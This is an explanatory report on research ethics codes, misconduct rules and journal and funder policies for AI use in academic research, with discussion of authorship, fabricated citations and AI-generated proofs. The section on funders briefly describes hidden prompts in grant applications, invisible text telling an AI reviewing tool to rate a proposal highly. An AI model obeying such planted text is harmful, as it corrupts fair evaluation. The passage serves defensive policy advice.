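# Codes of ethics for AI use in academic research: what they cover, where they are silent, and whether they change practice

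## What is a research code of ethics, and who writes the rules on AI?

A research code of ethics is a formal statement of researchers' duties to their colleagues, the people and animals they study, and the public. Academies, learned societies, universities and governments issue these codes. AI policies are narrower rules that journals, publishers, conferences and funders set for people who submit papers or apply for funding. A researcher who uses AI is usually subject to several of these codes and policies at once, and their requirements sometimes conflict.

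The AI in question is mostly generative AI, which produces text, code, images or data in response to instructions. Most AI rules in research are written with large language models (LLMs) in mind. These models work mainly with text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An AI agent plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. For example, it might write an analysis script, run it, detect an error and try again. The October 2026 version of the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) gives coding as an example of work that agents already do.

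Scientists use AI heavily. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (the sample size comes from Gamble's 2026 *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, which includes an interview with Codreanu). Nearly half of the respondents used some form of AI every day, and respondents estimated that it saved them an average of just under seven hours a week. Many of the study's authors work for Google, which sells such tools. Aiken and colleagues (2026) cite a worldwide survey in which the share of researchers using AI tools rose from 37% in 2024 to 58% in 2025, while only 27% felt adequately trained in them.

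The first AI rules for research date from 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. ALLEA, the federation of European academies, published a revised European code with clauses on AI on 23 June 2023 (CESAER, 2023). Some publishers had rules by then or soon after.

### Integrity and ethics

In everyday speech, "research ethics" covers everything a researcher ought to do. Specialists split it in two. Research integrity means honest conduct and reporting, including real data, an accurate account of the methods, and proper credit. Research ethics, in the narrow sense, means protecting participants, animals and anyone else a study might harm.

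Different people oversee the treatment of research subjects and the honesty of researchers. A researcher who wants to interview patients needs approval from an ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) before the study starts. Integrity officers generally step in only after a complaint about a researcher's honesty. The Royal Irish Academy's *Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* covers both. Grant applicants must confirm that their institution's ethics committee has approved the project, where it needs approval, and allegations of misconduct go to a Research Integrity Officer. American law separates the two more. *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), leaves the treatment of human and animal subjects to other regulations.

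A researcher who has an LLM invent survey answers and reports them as real has breached research integrity. AI use can also wrong participants even when the researcher reports every result truthfully, for example if the researcher pastes confidential interviews into a public chatbot.

### Four principles and a short list of offences

ALLEA builds *The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2023) on four principles:

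- **Reliability** concerns the quality of research, in its design, methods, analysis and use of resources.
- **Honesty** means developing, carrying out, reviewing and reporting research in a transparent, fair, full and unbiased way.
- **Respect** extends to colleagues, participants, society, ecosystems, cultural heritage and the environment, so this principle brings research ethics into what is otherwise an integrity code.
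- **Accountability** runs from the first idea to publication, and takes in management, supervision and the wider effects of the work.

None of the four principles depends on a particular technology. The European Commission says that "AI does not change the principles of responsible research" and presents its recommendations as existing expectations applied to AI. On this view, a researcher who uses an LLM has to check its output (reliability), report the part it played (honesty), keep other people's confidential information private (respect) and take personal responsibility for the result (accountability). The principles leave more specific rules to define how much checking is enough and which uses of AI are too minor to report.

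Research misconduct is much narrower than a failure to live up to the principles. ALLEA follows the traditional three-part definition. Fabrication is making up data or results and recording them as real. Falsification is manipulating materials, images or processes, or changing or leaving out data without justification. Plagiarism is using other people's work or ideas without proper credit. Below these, ALLEA lists "other unacceptable practices", such as misusing statistics, slicing one study into many papers, and hiding the use of AI in creating content or drafting publications. Hiding AI use therefore violates the European code but is not one of the three core offences. ALLEA considers practices on this second list sanctionable in their most serious forms.

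US federal agencies differ on whether their definition names AI. The HHS definition, which applies to allegations received since 1 January 2026, lists the same three offences without mentioning AI, although HHS revised the rule partly in response to technological change. The rule's preamble does mention AI, as a means of detecting falsified images. The National Science Foundation's definition covers the three offences whether a person commits them directly or through tools, "including [AI]-based tools" (quoted in NIH, 2026). NIH, the National Institutes of Health, is part of HHS and the main US funder of medical research.

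The omission at HHS matters less than it might seem, because its definition of misconduct depends on what the researcher did, not on the tool used. A finding of misconduct is possible only if the conduct departed significantly from the accepted practices of the research community, the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and the evidence makes the allegation more likely true than not. Honest error does not count. HHS defines recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, which could plausibly cover an author who knows that LLMs invent references and submits a bibliography unchecked. NIH and the government's Office of Research Integrity say that fabrication could include presenting non-existent references as real, or generating data with AI and claiming to have obtained it in some other way.

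NIH's further claim that copying substantial AI text without disclosure "could be plagiarism" is weaker. HHS defines plagiarism as taking "another person's" ideas, processes, results or words, and its definition of a person covers individuals, companies and other legal entities, but an LLM is none of these. Undisclosed AI text seems to fit the definition only where it reproduces a person's writing, which is hard to establish for ordinary chatbot prose. Some publishers prefer not to call many such disputes misconduct. The open-access publisher Frontiers, for example, argued in *AI in research* (2026) against treating every AI-related issue as misconduct while the boundaries of acceptable use remain unclear.

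### The layers of rules

International codes have the widest reach but the least power of their own. ALLEA, a federation of academies that cannot dismiss a researcher or withdraw a paper, describes the European code as a framework for self-regulation. The code gets its force from funding. According to ALLEA, the European Commission recognises it as the primary standard for all EU-funded research, so people who take EU grants also take on the code. The Commission's own guidelines on generative AI are expressly non-binding, and any specific legal or institutional requirement overrides them.

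Desmond and Dierickx, in *Research Integrity Codes of Conduct in Europe*, searched 32 European countries for national codes and by 2020 had found a leading national document in 24 of them. The documents agreed on what counts as egregious misconduct but differed on almost everything else. The European code has four principles, while Estonia's had six and the Dutch one had five. Desmond and Dierickx compared exact wording, so they counted the Dutch "scrupulousness" as a departure from "reliability", but they concede that codes with different wording may still agree in meaning. Differences in wording can matter legally, because judges may use a code as "soft" law when they decide a misconduct case. Two members of one international team could therefore face different outcomes for something they did together. National codes mostly take effect through the institutions that adopt them, but a few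 countries also have laws on misconduct. Denmark has had a statute on research misconduct since 2017, alongside its code.

Professional societies write codes for their members or adopt existing ones. ISSID, a society for psychologists who study individual differences, includes the whole European code as an annex to its own document. A society can expel a member or turn someone away from its conference, but it has no authority over that person's job.

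The rules that bind researchers at work come from their employer. The Royal Irish Academy applies its code to all staff, interns and students who do research under its auspices, and expects outside partners to follow their own institution's policy. Complaints go in writing to the Research Integrity Officer, who normally completes a preliminary review within 14 working days and, with another officer of the Academy, either dismisses the matter or refers it to the human resources department. Any penalty is therefore a matter of employment discipline. The Academy's code also prevails over national and international documents wherever they conflict. It draws on the 2017 edition of the European code and has no clause on AI, which shows that revisions to the European code can take years to reach employers' rules.

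The rules of journals and conferences apply to anyone who submits work to them, regardless of country or employer. Both can reject a paper, and journals can also correct or retract one after publication. They can also change their policies quickly. Oxford University Press revised its AI disclosure guidelines in September 2026 after research found that many authors were unsure when to disclose AI use (Research Information, 2026). Funders' rules apply to applicants and grant holders, and funders can refuse an application, stop a grant or withhold the next one.

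Law carries the heaviest penalties but has the narrowest scope. The HHS rule applies to institutions that seek or receive Public Health Service money for biomedical or behavioural research, and 6,394 institutions held the required assurances in March 2024. The institution investigates first, and the Office of Research Integrity reviews the result. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, HHS may then require a correction or retraction, issue a reprimand or impose special certification, among other measures. Separate regulations govern debarment from federal funding. A misconduct finding requires that the researcher departed from accepted practices, which HHS says include "commonly accepted professional codes or norms". A voluntary code on AI can therefore help decide a federal case, but only if the conduct was fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

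One recent case involved two of these layers, the publication and the employer. In September 2026 the president of Dartmouth College in the United States asked a committee to check whether its provost, Santiago Schnell, had followed Dartmouth's policies and the rules of the outlets that published the provost's work when using AI. In *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026), the committee found that Schnell had used Claude to substantially edit a manuscript for the journal *ChemSystemsChem*, troubleshoot code and generate figures, without making the disclosure the journal required. Schnell had told the president about relying on author instructions from before 2025, which had since changed. Schnell said that the updated instructions required disclosure only when AI was used to develop a paper, make substantive edits or translate, and that this was not such a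 case, but that disclosure "would have been the best approach". The committee found that the publisher had required disclosure since at least 2023. It also found that an opinion piece in the *Washington Post* breached the newspaper's AI policy, and that Schnell's conduct fell short of three Dartmouth policies. None of the findings was of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The committee did not recommend discipline because it was not acting under the college's complaint procedures.

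### How a rule is built

A rule on AI, from any layer, has to specify who must obey it, what they must do, how anyone would know whether they had complied, and what happens if they have not. A clause from NIH shows that a single rule can cover these points unevenly. In *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, NIH (2025) announced that it would not consider applications "substantially developed by AI", or containing sections that were, to be the applicants' original ideas.

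The clause binds everyone who applies to NIH for a grant from the 25 September 2025 receipt date onwards.

The requirement is looser. Applicants may not let AI substantially develop the application or any section of it. In the notice as first published on 5 August, NIH (2025) said that AI tools may be appropriate "for limited aspects or in specific circumstances". Most of what researchers do with an LLM, such as asking it to restructure an argument or draft a methods paragraph from notes, falls between limited help and substantial development, and the policy gives no criterion for telling the two apart.

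There is even less guidance on compliance. NIH refers to "the detection of AI" after an award but sets out no test for it. The University of California, San Francisco has filled part of the gap. Its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* requires lead investigators to sign a certification about their application before the university submits it. The signature does not reveal whether an investigator used AI, but it makes a later denial riskier.

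NIH is more specific about the consequences. It will not consider an application that breaks the rule. If AI use is discovered after the award, NIH may disallow costs, withhold future awards, and suspend or terminate the grant, and may at the same time ask the Office of Research Integrity to determine whether there was misconduct. Misconduct is a separate question because an applicant who openly states that an LLM drafted half the proposal has broken the rule, and could lose the grant, without fabricating anything or deceiving anyone.

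## What ethical problems does AI use raise for research?

Researchers use AI at every stage of a study, from the first idea to the peer review of the finished paper, and the ethical problem changes from stage to stage. Bjelobaba, Waddington and colleagues (2024), in *Research Integrity and GenAI*, tried out generative AI tools on typical tasks from each phase of research, with the European code as their guide. Their trials and later work point to the following problems, each of which strains one or two of the code's four principles more than the rest:

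| Stage | Typical problem | Principle under most strain |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | The tool proposes questions that others have already studied, and nobody can trace where a suggestion came from | Reliability |
| Literature | The tool invents references, or misses and misreports real ones | Reliability |
| Data | Researchers paste confidential material into a chatbot, or present a model's output as observations | Respect, honesty |
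| Analysis | Generated code contains errors, or rests on assumptions the researcher never chose | Reliability |
| Writing | Authors hide the tool's part in the work, or sign claims they cannot defend | Honesty, accountability |
| Review | Reviewers share a confidential manuscript with a chatbot, or let it form their judgement | Respect, accountability |

Some of the 2024 trials are out of date. In one literature search, 90% of the results were irrelevant. The errors depended heavily on the product: ChatPDF invented a list of authors for a paper, while NotebookLM answered the same questions about that paper correctly. Other problems depend less on the tool's quality. A transcription program that works well for most speakers may still work badly for some groups, and greater accuracy does not excuse a breach of confidentiality.

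Researchers disagree about how AI should be used in peer review. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) cites a *Nature* survey of 5,229 academics. More than 60% rejected letting AI write the initial report on a manuscript, but 57% accepted using it to help a human reviewer, for example by answering questions about the text.

### False content

An LLM writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by producing words that plausibly follow the ones before. It can therefore cite a paper that does not exist, with a credible title, a real journal and the names of people who work in the field. Such references are easier to count than most false content because a cited paper either exists or does not, whereas it can take an expert to spot a misleading summary or a faulty line of code.

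Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues made such a count for *Fabricated citations*, a letter published in *The Lancet* on 7 May 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), they scanned 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Of the 125.6 million references in those papers, the team kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, the number given to each record in the main index of medical literature, and excluded the other 23%. According to ThePrint, they checked the references against PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and used AI to separate fabrications from differences of format, such as an abbreviated title.

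Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate therefore rose about sixfold by 2025 and tenfold by early 2026. Both this article and CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) give a twelvefold rise, probably because they use a different measure for that figure, such as the number of fake references instead of the number of papers that contain one.

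The team found that fake references were rare. It detected 4,046 in 2,810 papers, or about one in every 24,000 references checked. Even in early 2026, the software found none in more than 99% of papers.

The true number is probably higher. The team excluded 23% of references, including any invented ones with no PubMed identifier and most references to books and reports. Practical Neurology adds that the archive covers only part of the biomedical literature, and that the team estimated the precision of its method (how many of the flagged references were fake) but not its recall (how many of the fakes it caught). Checking only whether a reference exists also misses real papers that do not support the sentence that cites them.

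The count also cannot establish that AI caused the rise. The letter lists paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes. The timing points towards AI, since the sharpest increase came in mid-2024, as AI writing tools spread. That was a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, but papers take months to write, review and publish. The explanations also overlap, because paper mills can use LLMs.

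Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers flagged for these references remained uncorrected. "Most people assume someone is checking," Topaz said. One false reference may not change a paper's conclusions, but it shows that none of the authors looked up a source they claimed to rely on. That raises the question of how far readers can trust a paper because of the names on it.

### Why journals refuse AI authors

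In the winter of 2022–2023, some researchers listed ChatGPT as an author of their papers. Resnik and Hosseini's *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* describes the reactions. Jenkins and Lin argued that an AI system can be an author if it contributes substantially. Thorp argued that it cannot, and that researchers should not use AI to prepare manuscripts at all. Most journals took a middle position, allowing researchers to use AI but not to list it as an author.

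The most influential definition of an author comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* has four criteria, and an author must meet all of them:

1. **Contribution:** a substantial part in conceiving or designing the work, or in gathering, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. **Drafting:** writing the paper, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content.
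3. **Approval:** agreeing to the final version.
4. **Accountability:** agreeing to answer for all aspects of the work, so that any question about its accuracy or integrity gets a proper investigation.

People who meet only some of the authorship criteria set by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) belong in the acknowledgements. ICMJE rules out chatbots as authors because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Its newer page, *Use of AI by Authors*, repeats the point and adds that journals may in some circumstances treat undisclosed AI use as misconduct. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, also excludes AI as an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work.

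Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (*Frontiers in Genetics*), argue that AI systems are not morally responsible for the results they produce. To be morally responsible for an outcome, one must have helped cause it, have had a duty in the matter, and be a moral agent, someone who understands duties and can act because of them. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop has caused the damage but is not a moral agent. The parent who failed to watch the child may be responsible instead. In their view, AI systems are like the child because they produce results but do not understand obligations as people do and have no inner motive to meet them. For the same reason, an AI system cannot give valid consent to publication, which journals also require of authors.

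Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers use less demanding criteria for moral agency and would grant current AI systems a degree of it. They also do not rule out that future systems could meet the more demanding criteria.

### Levy's objection and the reply

Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, accepts that AI cannot answer for a paper but denies that human authors always can. In a large medical study, a specialist in data analysis may barely understand the hypothesis. A doctor who runs one site of a trial may be unable to say anything useful about the rest of it. In some fields, researchers rely on models whose development nobody can now trace. Often not even the lead author can vouch for everything, yet journals list all these people as authors. By Levy's account, many people listed as authors in medical journals do not meet the ICMJE criteria,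 even at some ICMJE member journals.

ICMJE could reply that accountability requires less than this, perhaps only that an author be able to ensure someone investigates when a question arises. Levy answers that a research coordinator with no part in the study could do that just as well, or better, so the criterion would no longer distinguish authors from non-authors.

Levy sees three options for journals that require authors to be accountable. They could drop this requirement, in which case some AI systems may already deserve authorship. They could enforce it strictly and move many human co-authors into a lesser category, although some important studies would then have no author. Or they could hold each author accountable only for their own contribution, which would fit current practice best and still exclude AI.

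Mirończuk develops the idea of answering for one's own part of a paper by requiring "authorial warrant", the capacity to understand, justify and defend the claims within one's own contribution. The practical test is whether the author can reconstruct the reasoning and defend it without relying on the fact that a model produced it. The author does not have to be able to produce the result from scratch. The statistician in Levy's example passes this test for the statistics but does not need to pass it for the biology.

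How much warrant matters depends on what the author delegates. Mirończuk separates routine delegation, such as formatting or language editing, from cognitive delegation, in which the author uses a model's output to decide what to claim or why. The same task can be either. Finding references is routine if the researcher asks a model for a pool of possible references and then assesses each one, but cognitive if the model decides which studies count. Mirończuk allows cognitive delegation if the researcher evaluates the output in a way that suits the task, by checking sources, testing code or comparing alternative interpretations.

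Other writers also treat vouching for a paper as more important to authorship than writing it. Pennock's *AI and Responsible Authorship* describes scientific authorship as authorising a paper as a fair account of the evidence more than composing its text. *Authorship Without Writing*, by Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, compares LLM users to senior scientists who vouch for a paper without having written any of it.

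This reply answers Levy's objection to human authorship better than it explains why AI must be excluded from authorship. Mirończuk says that a model cannot hold warrant because it cannot understand, justify or defend a claim, but current models seem able to do at least the last two. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who found an AI-written proof of a famous conjecture in computer science impossible to read without AI help. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra for the properties of one of the paper's components and got reasonable answers, which the model had pieced together from all over the text. Whether that amounts to understanding is a hard philosophical question, and a rule about bylines should not depend on the answer.

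A stronger reason for journals to require a named human author is that research sanctions fall on people and institutions. A university can discipline a researcher and a funder can withhold a grant, but a model has no post, reputation or funding to lose. This reason is sufficient regardless of what the model understands.

### A test case: the minimum spanning tree paper

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight, where a link's weight might be the length of cable between two towns. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding one that uses no randomness and takes time proportional to the number of possible links. Computer scientists had wanted such a method for decades. They already had one that reached this speed by making random choices, and another that used no randomness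 but was slightly slower.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes three authors who say the main ideas behind their result were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They say they carefully verified the result, then simplified and clarified it.

The ICMJE criteria are for medical journals and do not bind computer scientists, but they give a useful test of who the author is.

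The three meet the ICMJE's contribution criterion only on a generous reading. If the model supplied the main ideas almost unaided, they did not substantially conceive the work, unless choosing a famous open problem counts. A mathematical proof has no data in the medical sense, though one could stretch "analysis" to cover verification. The ICMJE says that technical editing alone does not earn authorship, but simplifying a proof is more than that, since it can mean finding a better argument, and mathematicians value it.

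**Drafting.** They pass. ICMJE accepts critical review as an alternative to writing, and simplifying and clarifying the paper goes further than review.

**Approval.** They pass, because they posted the paper under their own names.

Researchers who use AI in a proof meet the standard of accountability if their checking left them able to answer questions about it. Careful verification is good evidence of that, and simplifying the proof is better evidence, because it is hard to simplify an argument without understanding it.

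The model, by contrast, made the central contribution and may have drafted some of the text, but Resnik and colleagues argue that it can neither approve a paper nor take responsibility for one. Under a strict reading of the authorship criteria, an important paper would therefore have no author.

Authorial warrant gives a more sensible answer. The three can be authors because they can defend the proof, whoever thought of it. Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, adapted a technique from their paper within the same month. Eriksson had reported that 944 comparisons per link were enough in the worst case, and Zadeh cut that to under 6. Their paper therefore explained its method well enough for others to use, which is a large part of what readers need from an author.

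Showing that a paper's claims are justified does not settle who deserves credit for them. A byline has traditionally told readers who had the ideas and who will answer for them. When AI supplies some of the ideas, the people named on the paper answer for ideas that were not all theirs. A candid statement about the AI use solves most of this problem, because readers and hiring committees can see what the named authors contributed. Without that statement, the byline would mislead them about who had the ideas.

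Other papers from November 2026 show that the human share of the work varies considerably. *Polynomial Lower Bounds for Steiner Shortcuts via Test Functions* (2026) also began with an AI discovery, when ChatGPT 6 Astra refuted a conjecture with very limited human interaction. Its human authors then simplified the proof over many rounds, arrived at a general framework that the original proof lacked, and wrote the core argument from scratch. They would clearly meet the contribution criterion. In *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 found an initial algorithm and a hardness result. The researchers simplified both, replaced part of the algorithm, wrote the manuscript, and stated that they take full responsibility for the results.

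Credit is even harder to assign when two groups ask the same model the same question. Scientific American reports that two teams posted proofs of the same result on the same day, both crediting GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. Members of both teams had heard the open question at the same institute earlier that month. The usual conventions would treat this as independent discovery by two groups of people, which seems to give the teams too much credit.

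### Responsibility for AI agents

Resnik and colleagues discuss the "no eligible authors" problem, in which nobody qualifies as an author. They reject listing the AI and say humans should instead contribute more from the start. If it is too late for that, they say someone might audit the data, suggest another interpretation or reproduce an experiment, although they admit that this is less than ideal.

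The advice is sound as a safeguard for experimental research, because an extra audit may catch an error, but it is weaker as a way to settle authorship. In the minimum spanning tree paper, later human work would not change where the ideas came from. If researchers add tasks mainly to earn a place on the byline, the paper gains little, and readers may overestimate the human contribution.

The *Frontiers in Genetics* paper deals mainly with AI agents that do research. It opens with an imagined day in which a scientist answers emails while a chief agent, two weeks into a project, directs other agents and robots, hires a few people for jobs that robots cannot do, and writes up the results. The scientist reads the draft, revises it and tells the agent to submit it. Resnik and colleagues place today's agents one stage short of full autonomy, still under human supervision. They give scientists who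 use agents three duties: to oversee and manage the agents carefully, to disclose accurately what the agents did, and to answer questions about the research from other scientists and the public.

Oversight is the hard problem because, as Resnik and colleagues concede, a researcher may not know every decision that went into a result when an agent works autonomously. They still want a human to take responsibility for the result's accuracy, because a human set the agent to work. That makes sense as a rule about blame, and employers and funders can apply it however little the researcher knew. But a researcher can accept blame for an analysis and still be unable to tell someone why the agent discarded forty patients' records. By Mirończuk's standard, the scientist in the imagined scenario would need to trace each important claim back through the decisions behind it. Doing that properly could take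 up much of the time the agent saved.

Some ethicists doubt that individual scientists can manage this alone. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes an essay that warns of a "responsibility gap", in which an error harms someone and no human is clearly responsible. The essay suggests that institutions may need new roles, such as specialists in validating AI output. These specialists could catch errors that a busy scientist would miss, but they would also divide the work further, bringing back the problem Levy described, in which no one is responsible for the whole.

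### Understanding and skill

In an influential 2024 account, Messeri and Crockett warned that even accurate AI output may create "illusions of understanding", in which scientists who rely on AI believe they understand more than they do. According to Mirończuk's summary of the argument, methods, questions and viewpoints may also narrow across a field, and the illusion makes this narrowing harder to notice.

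An individual researcher might ask a model why two variables move together and receive a fluent explanation. Because it reads like something the researcher could have written, they feel they understand it without having done the work that normally produces understanding. The gap in their understanding may stay hidden until someone asks a follow-up question.

Direct evidence that this happens to working scientists is thin. Mirończuk reviews three studies that bear on it, none of which involved experienced researchers:

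- Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had people write essays with or without an LLM. LLM users felt less ownership of their essays and were less able to quote from them. A follow-up session, with only 18 participants, suggested better recall among people who had first written without a model.
- Barcaui (2025) randomly assigned undergraduates to study with unrestricted access to ChatGPT or by traditional methods. The ChatGPT group scored lower on a test 45 days later.
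- Wong and Qiu (2026) found that free use of ChatGPT improved performance on a creative task, but that the advantage disappeared once people worked alone. People who came up with their own ideas before turning to the model did best on the later solo task.

These results concern memory and skill more than illusions of understanding. Showing such an illusion requires comparing how well people think they understand something with how well they actually do. The essay study comes closest to doing this, and its results are partly evidence against an illusion. People who remembered less of their essays also felt that the essays were less their own, so they seem to have had some sense of what they had missed.

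Scientists also overestimated their own understanding before AI. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin and colleagues argue that scientists may fail to notice the limits of their understanding even with a tool as familiar as linear regression, and that reviewers and editors encourage them to sound more certain than they are. Explaining something to a person who keeps asking for clarification can expose these limits, though not always. Heck (2026) is less worried in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, arguing that every scientific explanation is incomplete and that researchers who treat their theories as provisional already have tools for finding the weak points, such as formal models and preregistration (publicly committing to a prediction and an analysis before seeing the data).

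Heck's remedies would work on AI-assisted research too, since a prediction fails or succeeds regardless of who proposed it. But someone has to know enough to choose a revealing test, as *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, another response to Shiffrin and colleagues, points out. Scientists detect and correct illusions partly by thinking for themselves, so a scientist who hands the thinking to an LLM loses some of the ability to notice that something is wrong.

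*Context‐Stratified Mendelian Randomization*, a 2026 statistics paper conceived with the help of AI, suggests a reason why AI use might narrow the range of ideas that researchers collectively pursue. Models learn from published research, without the failed ideas, rejected grant applications and abandoned notebooks that help to form a scientist's judgement. The paper cites work suggesting that AI systems tend to propose ideas close to existing knowledge and are less likely than people to propose that an effect does not exist. This tendency cannot be very strong in every field, given what AI has recently done in mathematics.

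Messeri and Crockett's warning about illusions of understanding does not quite fit what has happened in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results, some with proofs that a computer had checked line by line in a language called Lean. Aaronson wrote the next day that almost no human had yet understood any of them. Moshkovitz, who had spent years trying to prove one of the conjectures now settled, found unexplained steps in the paper and citations that were "often irrelevant and confusing". Mathematicians knew that the theorem was true, but they were also aware that they did not yet understand why.

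Checking by computer therefore solves the problem of false content in such proofs, and does so better than human referees could, but it does not help people understand them. The human work on the minimum spanning tree and Steiner shortcut papers was largely an attempt to provide that understanding. Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean. A biologist who does not understand an AI-generated analysis usually cannot be sure it is right either, so in biology a loss of understanding also makes errors harder to catch.

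Researchers still in training may have the most to lose. The essay described by the Hastings Center warns that scientists may lose basic skills, and newcomers may learn less, if AI takes over routine research work. A doctoral student who has never cleaned a dataset by hand may not recognise a badly cleaned one. Given Wong and Qiu's result, Mirończuk suggests that students attempt a task themselves before consulting a model, at least when the aim is to learn reasoning they will later delegate. Supervisors and examiners could also question students in person, without access to a model, about their evidence, assumptions and choice of method. Mirończuk notes that nobody has yet tested whether such questioning builds understanding or measures it fairly.

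## What do the main codes require?

The main codes agree that people, not AI systems, are responsible for research, but they differ on much of what this implies. The European Commission's living guidelines are the broadest, with separate recommendations for researchers, their employers and their funders. Other documents each deal with a single activity: ICMJE and COPE cover publishing, NIH's 2025 notice covers writing grant applications, and the European Research Council has rules for the people who evaluate applications.

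### The European living guidelines

The living guidelines come from the ERA Forum, where European governments, the Commission and research organisations discuss research policy. *Guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2024), a notice from the Bavarian research-support agency BayFOR, dates the first version to March 2024. By then universities, funders and publishers had issued so much guidance that, in the European Commission's view, researchers had trouble deciding which to follow. The living guidelines offer a common reference, but they are non-binding and so cannot settle conflicts between other rules.

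The European Commission says it sets no new requirements, which is truer of some recommendations than of others. Researchers had to check their references and credit other people's work long before LLMs existed, but the advice to guard against instructions hidden in grant applications has no obvious predecessor.

In the May 2026 version, the European Commission gives researchers six recommendations:

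1. **Take responsibility for the output.** Researchers answer for whatever they produce with AI and do not name an AI system as an author. They check that each reference exists and that the AI's summary of it is right.
2. **Report substantial use.** A report can give the tool's name, version and date, and explain how it affected the research. Where relevant, researchers also share their prompts and the output. Because the same prompt can produce different answers, they aim for results that others can reproduce.
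3. **Protect confidential material.** Researchers keep unpublished or sensitive work out of external AI systems unless they have assurances that nobody will reuse it. They need consent, or another lawful basis, before giving such a system someone else's personal data.
4. **Obey the law.** AI output may reproduce another person's work or contain personal data, and the researcher has to deal with either.
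5. **Keep learning.** This includes choosing a tool that suits the task and limiting its environmental impact.
6. **Avoid substantial use in sensitive activities.** The main examples are peer review and the evaluation of research proposals.

"Substantial" means something different in the second recommendation than in the sixth. In the second, which covers researchers' own work, basic editorial help is not substantial, but reviewing the literature, interpreting an analysis or developing a hypothesis may be. The sixth applies when researchers judge other people's work. They may look up background information or an unfamiliar idea, but asking AI to help them understand a paper's main elements is already substantial. The stricter standard makes sense because understanding the paper is a large part of what the journal has asked reviewers to do.

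The European Commission also advises research organisations to train staff at every career stage, track their use of AI, and build the guidelines into their own rules. Where possible, they should run AI tools that they control themselves, so that researchers can use their data safely. They should also let researchers disclose AI use without fear of adverse effects. The Commission cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues suggesting that readers may score writing lower once they know that AI helped with it. Employers can promise not to penalise disclosure, but they can't control how outside reviewers react.

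The Commission says funders should ask applicants to declare substantial use of AI in preparing a proposal and to explain AI's role in the planned research. Funders may use AI in their own administration but not to assess a project's scientific content. They should also prepare for hidden prompts, which are instructions that a human reader cannot see but an AI tool may follow, such as invisible text telling the tool to rate the proposal highly. Keeping AI out of assessment reduces this risk, but hidden prompts could still mislead a tool that sorts or summarises applications.

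The Commission hires outside experts for its own evaluations. *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation* (European Ombudsman, 2026), published on 30 October, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked it to keep better records of those experts' use of AI and to strengthen accountability and transparency. The Commission had published expanded advice on the same subject two weeks before the request.

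### What the revisions changed

The second version of the guidelines appeared in April 2025 and the third on 8 May 2026. *Commission publishes update of ERA Living Guidelines on responsible use* (era.gv.at, 2026) describes the May revision as limited and technical, but the revision added two subjects. These are hidden prompts, as the European Commission's *Updated guidance on generative AI in research* explains, and AI used by third parties. For example, someone else's note-taking program might summarise a confidential meeting even though the researcher attending has followed every rule. The Commission advises researchers to tell outside contacts about such risks and to be open about their own use of these tools.

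Smaller edits also changed what researchers should do. In April 2025 the European Commission warned about invented citations, and in May 2026 it added that an AI summary of a real paper may also be wrong. It had originally told researchers to report meaningful AI use in the methods section or its equivalent, but now tells them to follow their journal's guidelines or their discipline's standards when reporting it, which removes one possible conflict with publishers. It also moved the advice on naming the tool's version and sharing prompts from the main text to a footnote, where readers are more likely to miss it.

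The fourth version followed on 16 October 2026. The European Commission calls it the most comprehensive update so far in its announcement, *ERA Living Guidelines on the responsible use of Generative AI in research* (2026). The new version adds guidance on AI agents and more detail on peer review and proposal evaluation.

The tone of the introduction also changed. In May the European Commission wrote that these tools could in many respects "harm research integrity", but in October it wrote that they could in some respects "challenge" it. The October version also cited mathematical problems recently solved with or by AI as a sign that AI could become a fundamental partner in research. But it told researchers always to consider whether AI is the right tool for the task, and stated that "confidentiality is non-negotiable". The document is not binding, but this wording makes fairly clear that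 the Commission considers confidentiality its least flexible recommendation.

The advice was revised twice within about five months, and many papers take longer than that to write and publish, so it may change while a project is under way. A university that copies the text into its own rules will soon have an outdated version, while one that only links to it will have rules that change without any decision by the university.

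### The AI clauses in the European code

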